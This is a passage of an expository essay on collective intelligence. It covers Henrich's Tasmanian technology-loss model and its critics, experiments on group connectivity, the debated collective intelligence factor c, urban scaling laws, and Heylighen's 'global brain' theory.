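Henrich made the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the archaeological record. Fish bones had disappeared shortly before, although fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat.

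Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else and attributed their loss of skills to their small population. He estimated that a learner could pick up a skill practised by one sex from roughly 800 of the 4,000 or so Tasmanians. With N = 800, skills with *a*/*b* above about 7.3 decay. He didn't measure *a* or *b* for any real skill, so the model shows only that such a loss was possible.

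In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. A theory that predicts the loss of difficult skills doesn't easily explain why they kept these and lost an easy one. Henrich has a partial answer, which is that some of the lost bone tools were probably used to sew warm clothes, and sewing those takes more skill than making the tools. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude.

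The evidence for fishing is also in doubt, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that fishing would then be a skill that never developed rather than one that was lost, which he finds equally puzzling. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived on similar food in a colder place. They fished, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools.

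### Counting tools

One island is too little evidence, so researchers have compared many societies. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They also counted each tool's working parts, so a stick for prying off clams scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Malekula, with some 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Smaller populations generally had fewer and simpler tools, but there were exceptions. Yap had 43 types with under 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. Yap's frequent contact with other islands may explain some of this, but the Trobriands had frequent contact too.

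Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders. It mostly doesn't appear among hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, and only two supported population size. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. Even the two positive results might instead reflect specialization, since larger societies have specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also has to farm.

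*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, objects that most of these studies used census figures. The theory is about the number of people who share information, and a small band that regularly meets its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool of learners than its census suggests. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody has measured the pool, one can explain away almost any negative result by saying the pool was larger or smaller than it looked.

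They also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point to fieldwork in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and to simulations in which population size makes no difference if everyone does so. Henrich and colleagues answer that people typically learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is visibly better. Henrich's original paper had already covered the case in which people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then *p* times as large, and the critical population stays the same.

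But that result assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they instead lose as much as they would copying anyone else, and the spread of skill is unchanged, the change in mean skill is *pb* ln N − (*a* − 0.577*b*). With *p* = ½ and *a*/*b* = 7, the critical population rises from 616 to 616², or about 380,000. This rough calculation suggests that the critics were right to worry about the copying rule, and that a little copying of the best may not be enough to answer their objection.

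In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) later explained that they were criticising the use of population size to explain the archaeological record, and had never meant to deny that it matters in cultural evolution. So the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it explains particular cases in prehistory is weak.

Laboratory experiments can control group size. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learn to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups were more likely to retain both skills and to improve them. In the experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people folded paper planes over several "generations", with each learner seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight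 distances improved only when learners saw one predecessor, and even then no more than when people practised alone. The paper suggests that learners couldn't keep several planes in mind at once. Having more models to copy helps only if learners can tell which is best and remember how it was made.

### Too well connected

Henrich's formula suggests that it is best to let everyone learn from everyone, because anything that adds to the pool of learners helps. David Lazer and Allan Friedman tested this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) by giving 100 simulated agents the same problem, made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so improving one could make others worse. In each round, an agent copied a neighbour that was doing better. If no neighbour was, it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change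 if it helped.

When every agent could see every other, a good solution spread almost at once and the average score shot up. Then progress stopped, because everyone had the same solution and no single change could improve it. Agents arranged in a line, each seeing only its nearest neighbours, did worse at first and better in the end. Good solutions travelled slowly along the line, which gave agents further off time to find something different. The agents in the full network were stuck for much the same reason that a crowd with correlated errors is worth only a few judges. (People who all consult the same AI model may run a similar risk.)

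Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, did the experiment with people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy against a virtual virus, choosing three ingredients at a time from an initial six. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

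In half the groups, everyone saw all the others' remedies after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and members occasionally visited another pair.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| both | 0% | 58.3% |

The last line means seven of the 12 partly connected groups against none of the 12 fully connected ones, a gap that is hard to put down to luck. All seven then combined the two ingredients into something better. The fully connected groups led early, but they found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and then stayed with it. Once a group has A2, going back to plain ingredients to look for B1 means accepting worse scores for a while, and hardly anyone does that when a neighbour is doing well with A2. In the partly connected groups, one pair might take the A path and another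 the B path, and a visitor could then bring the two together. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so a visitor had nothing new to bring.

Derex and Boyd's result depends on their game's design, which made progress require combining two separate lines of work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had earlier found the opposite, that better-connected groups did better, in a game where people searched a map for the highest reward. Derex and Boyd explain that players could jump to any point on that map, so a group stuck in a low-reward area could leave it in one move. Many technologies are more like the remedies in Derex and Boyd's game, because one can't try out a wheelbarrow before somebody has made a wheel.

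Isolation can also do harm. The students could copy a remedy perfectly just by looking at it, but a small, isolated community that depends on imperfect copying may lose its skills in the way Henrich describes. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of isolation to work best. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) report that culture accumulates most at intermediate levels of fragmentation. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, extra links always raised the highest level of development that a population reached but steadily reduced the number of different innovations. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links.

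Hunter-gatherers such as the BaYaka live in something like this middle state, in separate camps that occasionally exchange knowledge. That may have helped them build up their 32 medicines, but it is hard to check because the process may take many lifetimes.

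## Can the intelligence of a group be measured?

A group of the students who did well at mixing remedies against a virtual virus might be bad at guessing the weight of an ox. When people call someone intelligent, they usually mean that the person would do well at most mental tasks. Psychologists have studied that claim about individuals for over a century, and researchers can apply the same method to groups.

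### One number for many tests

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Marks in Latin and mathematics, for example, could instead have been unrelated or even negatively correlated, because studying one leaves less time for the other.

Factor analysis condenses such a pattern. A researcher gives k tests to many people, puts all the scores on a common scale, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the share of the variation that the sum captures is

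(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

Five unrelated tests give 20 percent, and five tests that correlate at 0.28 give 42 percent. (The formula for the error of a crowd contains the same expression, because both come down to the variance of an average. Correlation spoils a crowd, but here it is what the tester hopes to find.)

In real intelligence tests, this first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation, and any further factors account for much less. Psychologists call it *g*, for general intelligence. It summarises the correlations without explaining them. But a test of an hour or less predicts school grades and success in many jobs, so *g* is useful whatever causes the correlations.

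### The c factor

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a general factor in the performance of 40 randomly formed groups of three. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, reasoned about a moral question, planned a shopping trip and typed out a text together. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 and averaged 0.28. The first factor, which they named *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the next for 18 percent.

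The 43 percent is hardly a separate finding, since the formula above gives 42 percent for five tasks that correlate at 0.28. The 43 percent figure also includes variation specific to individual tasks. When Woolley and colleagues counted only what the tasks had in common, *c* accounted for 31 percent.

The fact that *c* predicts performance on new tasks is better evidence. At the end of the session each group played checkers against a computer, and its result correlated 0.52 with *c*, but only 0.18 with its members' average intelligence and 0.13 with that of its brightest member. A second study gave an architectural design problem to 152 groups of two to five people. Among 63 people who worked on it alone, the more intelligent did better (a correlation of 0.33). In groups, *c* predicted the result, but average intelligence was not a significant predictor. Still, a non-significant result is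 weak evidence of no effect. The checkers correlation of 0.18 came from 40 groups, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47.

Across the two studies, the researchers found these correlations with *c*:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
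| Intelligence of the brightest member | 0.19 |
| Average intelligence | 0.15 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people look at a photograph of someone's eyes and judge what that person is feeling. Women scored higher on it, which seems to account for most of the link between *c* and the proportion of women. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. The figure for speaking turns comes only from the groups that wore recording badges. Nobody instructed some groups to take turns and others not to, so we can't tell whether equal talking improves a group or competent groups just happen to talk that way.

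### Other researchers' groups

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples in 2017 and concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. In the first of the original studies, for example, *c* shares 74 percent of its variation with the visual puzzles but only 14 percent with brainstorming and 18 percent with moral reasoning. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks that a team's performance depends on several things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skill, and that these can't be reduced to a single factor.

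Tasks can also correlate because some groups make little effort. Suppose that one group in ten scores two standard deviations lower on every task for this reason, and that the tasks are otherwise unrelated. The tasks will then correlate at 0.26, almost the figure that Woolley and colleagues found. They also found that motivation didn't predict *c*, which counts against this explanation, but the example shows that a few unmotivated groups can be enough to produce a general factor.

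In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples from studies up to November 2019. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the collective intelligence factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. This pattern is uncomfortable, though the independent attempts failed in different ways.

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no general factor in 86 groups that communicated by text. In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, they write that groups good at one task were no more likely to be good at another, and suggest that *c* reflects an ability to work face to face. Woolley's collaborators had found a general factor in both settings. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the first factor accounted for 49 percent of the variation among groups that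 talked and 41 percent among groups that only typed. Barlow and Dennis's evidence is weaker because they used only three tasks, and a factor is harder to distinguish from chance when there are few tasks to correlate.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a general factor of group intelligence, *c*, in three studies with 106 groups. But the average intelligence of the members accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, so *c* mostly reflected individual intelligence, *g*. Social sensitivity, turn-taking and the proportion of women made no significant difference.

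*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It reports strong evidence for a general factor, *c*, that predicts a group's performance on further tasks. How the members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and then the composition of the group. The research team included Woolley. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object that all 22 studies were the team's own and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which conflicts with its findings. Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise, but it can't explain why some laboratories find the factor and others don't.

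The practical advantage of *c* is also smaller than the checkers result suggests. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that its average correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26. In the same kind of study, the correlation for average intelligence was only 0.06, but that figure comes from just five samples. In earlier meta-analyses, which covered group performance more broadly, it was 0.28. Anyone choosing a team might therefore do about as well with ordinary intelligence tests.

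More recent studies suggest that the answer depends a good deal on the tasks. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of students problems with definite right answers. A single factor fitted the pairs' accuracy and correlated 0.65 with the members' own intelligence. Social sensitivity helped, even when measured with a different test, but equal turn-taking didn't. On the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, people averaged 48 percent alone and 70 percent after talking to their partner, though seeing each question for the second time may have helped. The pairs were more or less taking an intelligence test together, so it isn't surprising that intelligence mattered. Tasks such as negotiating or brainstorming may depend more on how people work together.

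The number of factors is also in doubt. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two in 29 student groups, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning about new problems. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their data set has the same totals as that of Riedl and colleagues, so this is a new reading of old evidence. It is still interesting because Woolley was among the researchers who first proposed a single factor.

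Groups that do well on one short, well-defined task probably tend to do somewhat better on others. It is much less clear that they do so because of an ability separate from their members' abilities, and the evidence that taking turns helps is weaker still. *c* only ranks groups against each other, so a group could have the highest *c* of those tested and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

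### Measuring who speaks when

A battery of tasks takes up a group's time, and a group busy with real work may not want to stop for it. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, tried to predict performance from a record of who was active when. They used *integrated information*, or phi, which neuroscientists had proposed as a measure of consciousness. It is the information that a system's past gives about its present, minus what one gets by treating its parts separately:

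phi = I(whole before; whole now) − I(part 1 before; part 1 now) − I(part 2 before; part 2 now)

I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The two parts come from dividing the system where they depend on each other least.

Suppose that two people are each either talking or silent, and that all four combinations are equally common. If each person keeps doing what they did two seconds ago, the pair's past gives 2 bits of information about its present. Each person's past gives 1 bit about their own present, so phi is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If each person instead does what the *other* did two seconds ago, the pair's past still gives 2 bits, but each person's past gives none about their own present, so phi is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2.

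Engel and Malone computed phi for 68 groups of four, using microphones or chat logs. It correlated 0.37 with the groups' *c* scores, so the two share about 14 percent of their variation. Without one borderline case, the correlation was 0.29. Phi doesn't measure the content of what people say, so four people arguing could score as high as four people solving a puzzle. Engel and Malone also point out that simpler measures, such as how equally people take part, might predict performance just as well.

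They then studied the edit histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. Finding the right cut means trying every way of dividing the editors in two, and there are 8,191 ways for 14 editors and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. They therefore used an approximation that treats each editor as a separate part. In the 60 days before an article reached its current quality rating, phi was higher for articles that reached the top ratings, even after allowing for the number of editors and edits. This might partly reflect how Wikipedia awards those ratings, since reviewers ask for changes to a candidate article and its editors respond.

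The researchers' last case was the internet. They used one-minute samples of traffic through a link in San Jose, taken about every six months over six years. They analysed 100 machines at a time, and phi rose over the period under three of the four methods they used to choose the machines. It didn't rise when they chose machines purely at random, but they hadn't expected it to, because such machines seldom interact much. People who believe in a global brain may find the rise suggestive, but the researchers had no measure of how well the internet performs. Their result shows only that its traffic became more intricate in one respect.

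### Do bigger cities think better?

Cities do have measures of performance, because statisticians already count their output. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, summarise a well-known line of work by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and their collaborators. Many kinds of economic and innovative output grow with a city's population N roughly as

Y = Y₀N^β

with β above 1, while infrastructure grows with an exponent below 1. In 2007, Bettencourt, West and colleagues reported exponents of about 1.27 for new patents and 1.12 for total wages in American cities. At an exponent of 1.15, a city with twice the population has 2^1.15 ≈ 2.22 times the output, or 11 percent more per person. A city ten times as large has 41 percent more per person.

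The usual explanation is that people in larger cities meet more people and so exchange more ideas. That would make the exponent a measure of collective intelligence of a sort. But serious crime had an exponent of about 1.16, so the extra contact doesn't only help people solve problems.

The exponent also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. If the boundary leaves out the commuter belt, commuters add to the city's output but not to its population, which inflates output per person. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using population density and commuting. Most quantities grew roughly in proportion to population, and where they didn't, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. Cosma Shalizi had argued in 2011 that plots of total output make the power law look more accurate than it is, because a city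 of a million will produce far more than a town of ten thousand whether or not the law holds. He found that the size of American cities predicted rather little of their output per person, and that other curves fitted as well as a power law.

Ambitious and well-educated people also move to big cities, which would make those cities more productive even if their residents never interacted. In 2019, Marc Keuschnigg, Selcan Mutgan and Peter Hedström used Swedish population registers to separate the two effects. They attributed only about half of the growth in total wages beyond what population growth would predict to social interaction. If the same held for an exponent of 1.15, interaction would account for 0.075 of the 0.15 above 1, and its effect when a city doubled in size would be to make each person about 5 percent more productive instead of 11 percent.

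"Doubling a city" is imprecise in any case, because an exponent from comparing London with Leeds in the same year doesn't show what would happen to Leeds if it grew. Zhang and colleagues describe a theory of growth over time, in which larger cities innovate faster, grow faster still, and head for infinite size in a finite time unless some new technology resets the process.

### Testing a whole society

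The studies of small groups suggest that an intelligence test for a society would need a varied set of tasks, roughly the same for every society. One could compare how quickly countries contain epidemics, how well they forecast their own budgets and how often their bridges collapse. The results would probably correlate, but the first factor might be little more than wealth, because a rich country can buy good results on all three.

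It would also need many societies to compare. There are only about 200 countries, and they copy each other's laws, schools and machines. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies in the 1880s, Galton objected that neighbours who had borrowed a custom from one another didn't count as separate cases. The effective number of societies, like the effective number of judges, may be much smaller than the number listed. The planet as a whole can be compared only with its own past or with some fixed standard.

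The hardest part would be separating the society's ability from its members'. Researchers can randomly assign students to groups, but they can't randomly assign citizens to societies. Comparing a society with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because people today have had far more schooling than their great-grandparents. Migrants provide some evidence, since the same person often earns several times as much after moving from a poor country to a rich one. Much of the difference must therefore come from the place, but that includes its ports and power stations as well as its ways of sharing knowledge. None of the measures above, from *c* to the urban exponents, meets all of these requirements, and migration can't provide similar evidence about the planet as a whole.

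## How is a global brain supposed to work?

No one can yet test the planet's intelligence, so the case for a global brain depends largely on whether anyone can explain how one would work. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel has made the most persistent attempt. He works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. *The Global Brain FAQ*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, a site he helped to found, describes the global brain as a network that no person, organisation or machine controls.

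### Organism, encyclopedia, mind

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the idea to three older ones: that society is an organism, that all knowledge belongs in one public record, and that humanity is growing into a higher mind.

Herbert Spencer thought that societies and animals both become more complex as they grow, consist of parts that depend more and more on each other, and outlive those parts. But he didn't think that society had a brain, because everybody in a society feels and thinks, while only a few organs do so in an animal. A century later, the systems theorist James Grier Miller listed the functions that any living system must perform, whether a cell or a country. The biologist Gregory Stock (1993) named the global organism "Metaman" and compared its railways and communication networks to arteries and nerves.

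H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) proposed a permanent encyclopedia, with a large staff who would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date. He hoped it would give people a common understanding and so lead to world peace. Wikipedia now provides much of the encyclopedia Wells wanted. Heylighen thinks it comes close to a world memory but is still far from an active brain, since an encyclopedia doesn't make decisions.

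The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution produces increasingly complex and conscious beings, and that a global network of thought, the "noosphere", would eventually unite humanity in a kind of super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed his main works, which came out only after his death in 1955. In 1982, the British writer Peter Russell updated the idea and named it the "global brain".

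Russell and others also offered a numerical argument. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, by Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys, puts the human cortex at 10 billion nerve cells. The world will soon have about as many people, and complex systems often reorganise themselves once they have enough parts and fast enough connections. Heylighen objects that the whole brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. This doesn't defeat the argument by itself, because newer counts give the cortex about 16 billion, not so far from the original figure. But the number explains little. Nobody claims that long-finned pilot whales have a noosphere, though they seem to have roughly twice as many neurons in their cortex as people do.

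### A new level of control

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the computer scientist Valentin Turchin gave a more precise account of how higher levels arise. He defined a *metasystem transition* as a step in which separate systems come under a new mechanism that controls them all, and form one larger system. Single cells became animals in this way. Cells that had divided whenever they could came to divide only when signals from the rest of the body allowed it.

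Turchin found the same step inside nervous systems. Jerking away from heat is a reflex, and an animal that learns which sights and smells come before heat has acquired something that controls its reflexes. He expected the next transition to join people into a "superbeing" by directly connecting their nervous systems.

The definition describes what happens in a transition but doesn't explain why the parts would submit to the new control. Cells in a body are nearly identical genetically, so a skin cell that never reproduces still helps its genes survive. Bees in a hive are close relatives. Most people aren't closely related, and someone who benefits from cooperation without contributing will often do better than those who contribute. Heylighen therefore grants that humanity is not yet a superorganism. In 2007 he compared society to a sponge, whose cells can live together or apart.

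He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that culture could sustain cooperation, as kinship does. People tend to adopt the norms of the majority, which puts pressure on anyone who cheats. Groups with cooperative norms then outcompete other groups, so those norms spread. The evolutionist John Stewart has a related theory about rulers. A warlord may seize a community to exploit it, but he has to make it prosper or a rival will replace him.

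Both theories depend on competition between groups, and a planet-wide society would have no rivals. If that competition is what keeps cheating down, it would stop working at the level where the global brain is supposed to form. Norms and institutions that spread earlier might survive by habit, but neither theory gives a reason to expect them to improve.

### Passing a problem along

Heylighen's *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain* treats individual people as agents. Each agent has one list of numbers describing its present situation and another describing the situation it needs. The difference between the two lists is a *challenge*, which may be a problem or an opportunity. The agent deals with whatever part it can and passes the rest to another agent. The links between agents have directions and weights, and a link that proves useful grows stronger.

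Heylighen's *Challenge propagation* describes a problem travelling through a space of agents, whereas models of problem solving usually have an agent searching through possible solutions.

Suppose a village pump fails because of a clogged filter, a jammed valve and a worn seal. Fixing these earns 2, 5 and 3 points respectively, so the challenge is (2, 5, 3). Ana cleans the filter, which leaves (0, 5, 3). She knows Ben, a mechanic, and Chloe, who sells parts, and she chooses which of them to pass the challenge to with probability proportional to the weight of her link to each. Both links have a weight of 0.5, so each person has an even chance. She happens to pick Ben. He frees the valve and passes (0, 0, 3) to Chloe, who supplies the seal.

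A simple rule for learning is that a link that has just carried a challenge keeps nine-tenths of its weight and gains a tenth of the points the receiver earned. Ana's link to Ben goes from 0.5 to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and Ben's link to Chloe goes to 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. If the same thing happens again, the weights change as follows:

| | At first | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
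| Weight, Ana to Ben | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.355 |
| Weight, Ben to Chloe | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Weight, Ana to Chloe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Ana asks Ben first | 50% | 66% | 73% |

If Ana had gone to Chloe first, and Chloe could do nothing until someone had opened the pump, that link would have fallen to 0.45. Either way, Ana becomes more likely to ask the right person, and the network gets better at repairing pumps even though nobody has a plan of the whole network.

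When Heylighen presented *Towards a Global Brain* (2014) at a summer school in Montreal, a listener asked about all the spam and false information that people pass around. Heylighen answered that a link grows stronger only if the receiver benefits, and nobody benefits from spam. This answer works well for spam, which people recognise and resent, but poorly for a false rumour that people enjoy, because the receiver feels better off and so strengthens the link.

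The rule also gives too little credit to go-betweens. If Ben couldn't repair pumps but knew that Chloe could do all of the remaining work, he would earn nothing and Ana's link to him would weaken, even though asking him had solved her problem. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Artificial neural networks usually solve it by sending corrections backwards through all the connections that contributed to a result. People have rough equivalents, such as referral fees and gratitude, and a global brain would need something like them on a large scale.

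### Senses, memory and control

Most of the parts that the model needs are supposed to exist already. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, adapts Miller's list of functions and finds a place in society for each:

| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Eyes, ears and other sense organs | Reporters, researchers, polls, seismographs, satellites |
| Interpreting | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion |
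| Remembering | Networks of neurons | Libraries, schools, databases |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |
| Acting | Nerves that drive muscles | Managers, engineers, drivers, automated machines |

Control is harder to place, since nobody is in charge. Heylighen borrows from the psychologist William Powers, who thought of behaviour as a loop in which an organism compares what it perceives with what it wants, acts to reduce the difference, and perceives the result. A thermostat contains the whole loop in one device, but many people can also share one. In a market, the goal is to meet demand, the price reflects any gap between demand and supply, and producers respond by making more or less.

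The loop has to amplify to work well. Suppose that bad weather takes 10 tonnes of a crop off the market and that producers add G tonnes for every tonne of shortage that remains. The final shortage s then satisfies s = 10 − Gs, which gives

s = 10/(1 + G)

With G = 1, half of the shortage remains, and with G = 9, one tonne remains. But this assumes that producers respond at once. If they need a season to grow the extra crop and plant according to the current shortage, then with G = 9 they will grow 90 extra tonnes to fill a gap of 10, leaving a surplus of 80. Economists have described milder cycles of this kind in pig farming since the 1920s. Heylighen argues more generally that falling costs of trade and transport can make some processes unstable, and that society therefore needs a better nervous system to control them.

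Hayek described much the same mechanism without calling it a brain. But describing it in terms of control raises a useful question about how strongly and quickly a society responds to a disturbance. One could measure that response for grain or vaccines.

### What has anyone built?

Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to make part of the web learn. They based their method, described in *World Wide Web as Super Brain* (1996), on the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one fires shortly after the other. In their version, when a reader visits two pages within a short time, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears if there was none. Pages display only links with enough weight, so readers stop seeing the unpopular ones.

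They tested such rules on a small network with one page for each of 150 common English nouns. The links between the pages were random at first. Volunteers moved from word to word, choosing whichever linked word seemed most closely related. Each choice strengthened the link they followed and, slightly, the link in the opposite direction. Moving from one word through a second to a third also strengthened a direct link from the first to the third. After a few thousand choices, the links made sense. "Knowledge", for example, had gained links to "education" and "experience".

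The experiment showed that a network can organise itself from the clicks of people who never talk to each other. But the network only recorded links the volunteers already knew, such as the one between knowledge and education. The experiment tested the network only as a memory, so it didn't show whether such a network would help people solve problems.

Extending the method to the whole web was difficult because servers would have had to agree on how to share data and change one another's links. Principia Cybernetica Web mentions an alternative, one huge database of everybody's browsing run like a search engine's, but dismisses it as a short-term solution that fits poorly with a distributed brain. A quarter of a century later, companies use such databases to recommend much of what people read and watch. Learning from clicks has been very successful, but companies control it centrally and use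 it for their own purposes.

Heylighen's group used a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation to set up a Global Brain Institute, which began to simulate the model of travelling challenges. One listener in Montreal complained that the simulation supported a fairly uncontroversial assumption, that agents benefit from coordinating. The complaint seems fair, because a programmer who writes rules that strengthen whatever links bring benefits has nearly built in a rise in total benefit. A more informative simulation would start from data on a real network, such as referrals between doctors, and predict which links will form next.

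Heylighen's *The offer network protocol* (2016) proposes a more practical system, which would match what people and machines can offer with what others need. If a baker needs a bicycle repair, the bicycle mechanic needs a translation and the translator needs bread, software could detect this and arrange all three exchanges. The paper provides mathematical foundations and a roadmap but no trial, so the claim that the system would grow into a global brain remains untested.

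### Does the comparison explain anything?

In Heylighen's scheme, the market is an organ of both sensing and decision. He sees no difficulty in this, because his categories are functions, and one part can perform several. But almost any society that lasts will have people who notice things, remember them and act. It is hard to imagine a society that wouldn't fit the scheme, so the comparison tells us little about our own.

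The differences between people and neurons may matter more than the similarities. Listeners in Montreal pointed out that people, unlike neurons, have wills of their own, can leave a network, and can change their behaviour because they know about the global brain. Heylighen replied that networks of this kind are robust. If one Wikipedia editor leaves, another can usually continue from the traces left behind. This answers the objection about people leaving, but not the one about people changing their behaviour, since they can study how the network allocates attention and sell advice on getting more of it.

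Heylighen's more general defence is that whether society really is an organism matters less than whether it is useful to treat it as one. The theory should then be judged by its predictions. In 2007, he expected an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values. Automated warehouses and security software have made progress, but this was easy to foresee without thinking of society as a superorganism. The consensus was a bolder prediction, and so far it looks wrong. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and personal freedom.

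Heylighen has also cited Bollen's work as a sign of collective feeling, saying that the stock market tends to rise when the mood on Twitter is positive. But the original study, by Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng (2011), found that calmness improved its predictions and that a simple measure of positive mood did not. The test covered only 15 trading days, and Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav (2017) could not reproduce the result.

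Other claims are too vague to test. After the talk in Montreal, Heylighen told a student that the global brain had existed for a long time and that the web had only increased its abilities. If any society whose members talk to each other has a global brain to some degree, no observation could show that there isn't one. The useful questions are then about degree, such as how much faster a good idea reaches the people who need it.

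### Cells and citizens

Another objection to comparing society to a body is political. Heylighen acknowledges that people have often used the comparison to defend the powerful. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, is supposed to have calmed rebellious commoners by telling them that the hands should not revolt against the rest of the body. Marxists dislike the comparison because it hides conflict between classes, and believers in free markets dislike it because it seems to justify sacrificing people to the state.

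Spencer concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members, and not the other way round, because only the members can feel. Claiming that the whole has feelings would remove his reason for putting the members first, so there is good reason to be careful with such claims.

Heylighen replies that he has a different kind of organism in mind, one that has no central ruler and depends on its members being different. A global brain in which everyone thought alike would be no cleverer than one person. Principia Cybernetica Web compares the global brain's rules to traffic laws, which take away the freedom to drive on the wrong side of the road but let people travel safely. An intelligent web would only give advice, which anyone could ignore.

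The same document says that those who join will gain such an advantage that others will have to imitate them or be left behind. A person can then still refuse the advice, but loses more by refusing as more people accept it. Evo Busseniers, who worked on the institute's simulations, was less reassuring than Heylighen. In *Let's interplay!*, Busseniers (2015) warned that agents form a structure which then controls them, and gave addiction and the state as examples. Busseniers proposed instead a diverse world with constant change and opposition.

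### AI and the living planet

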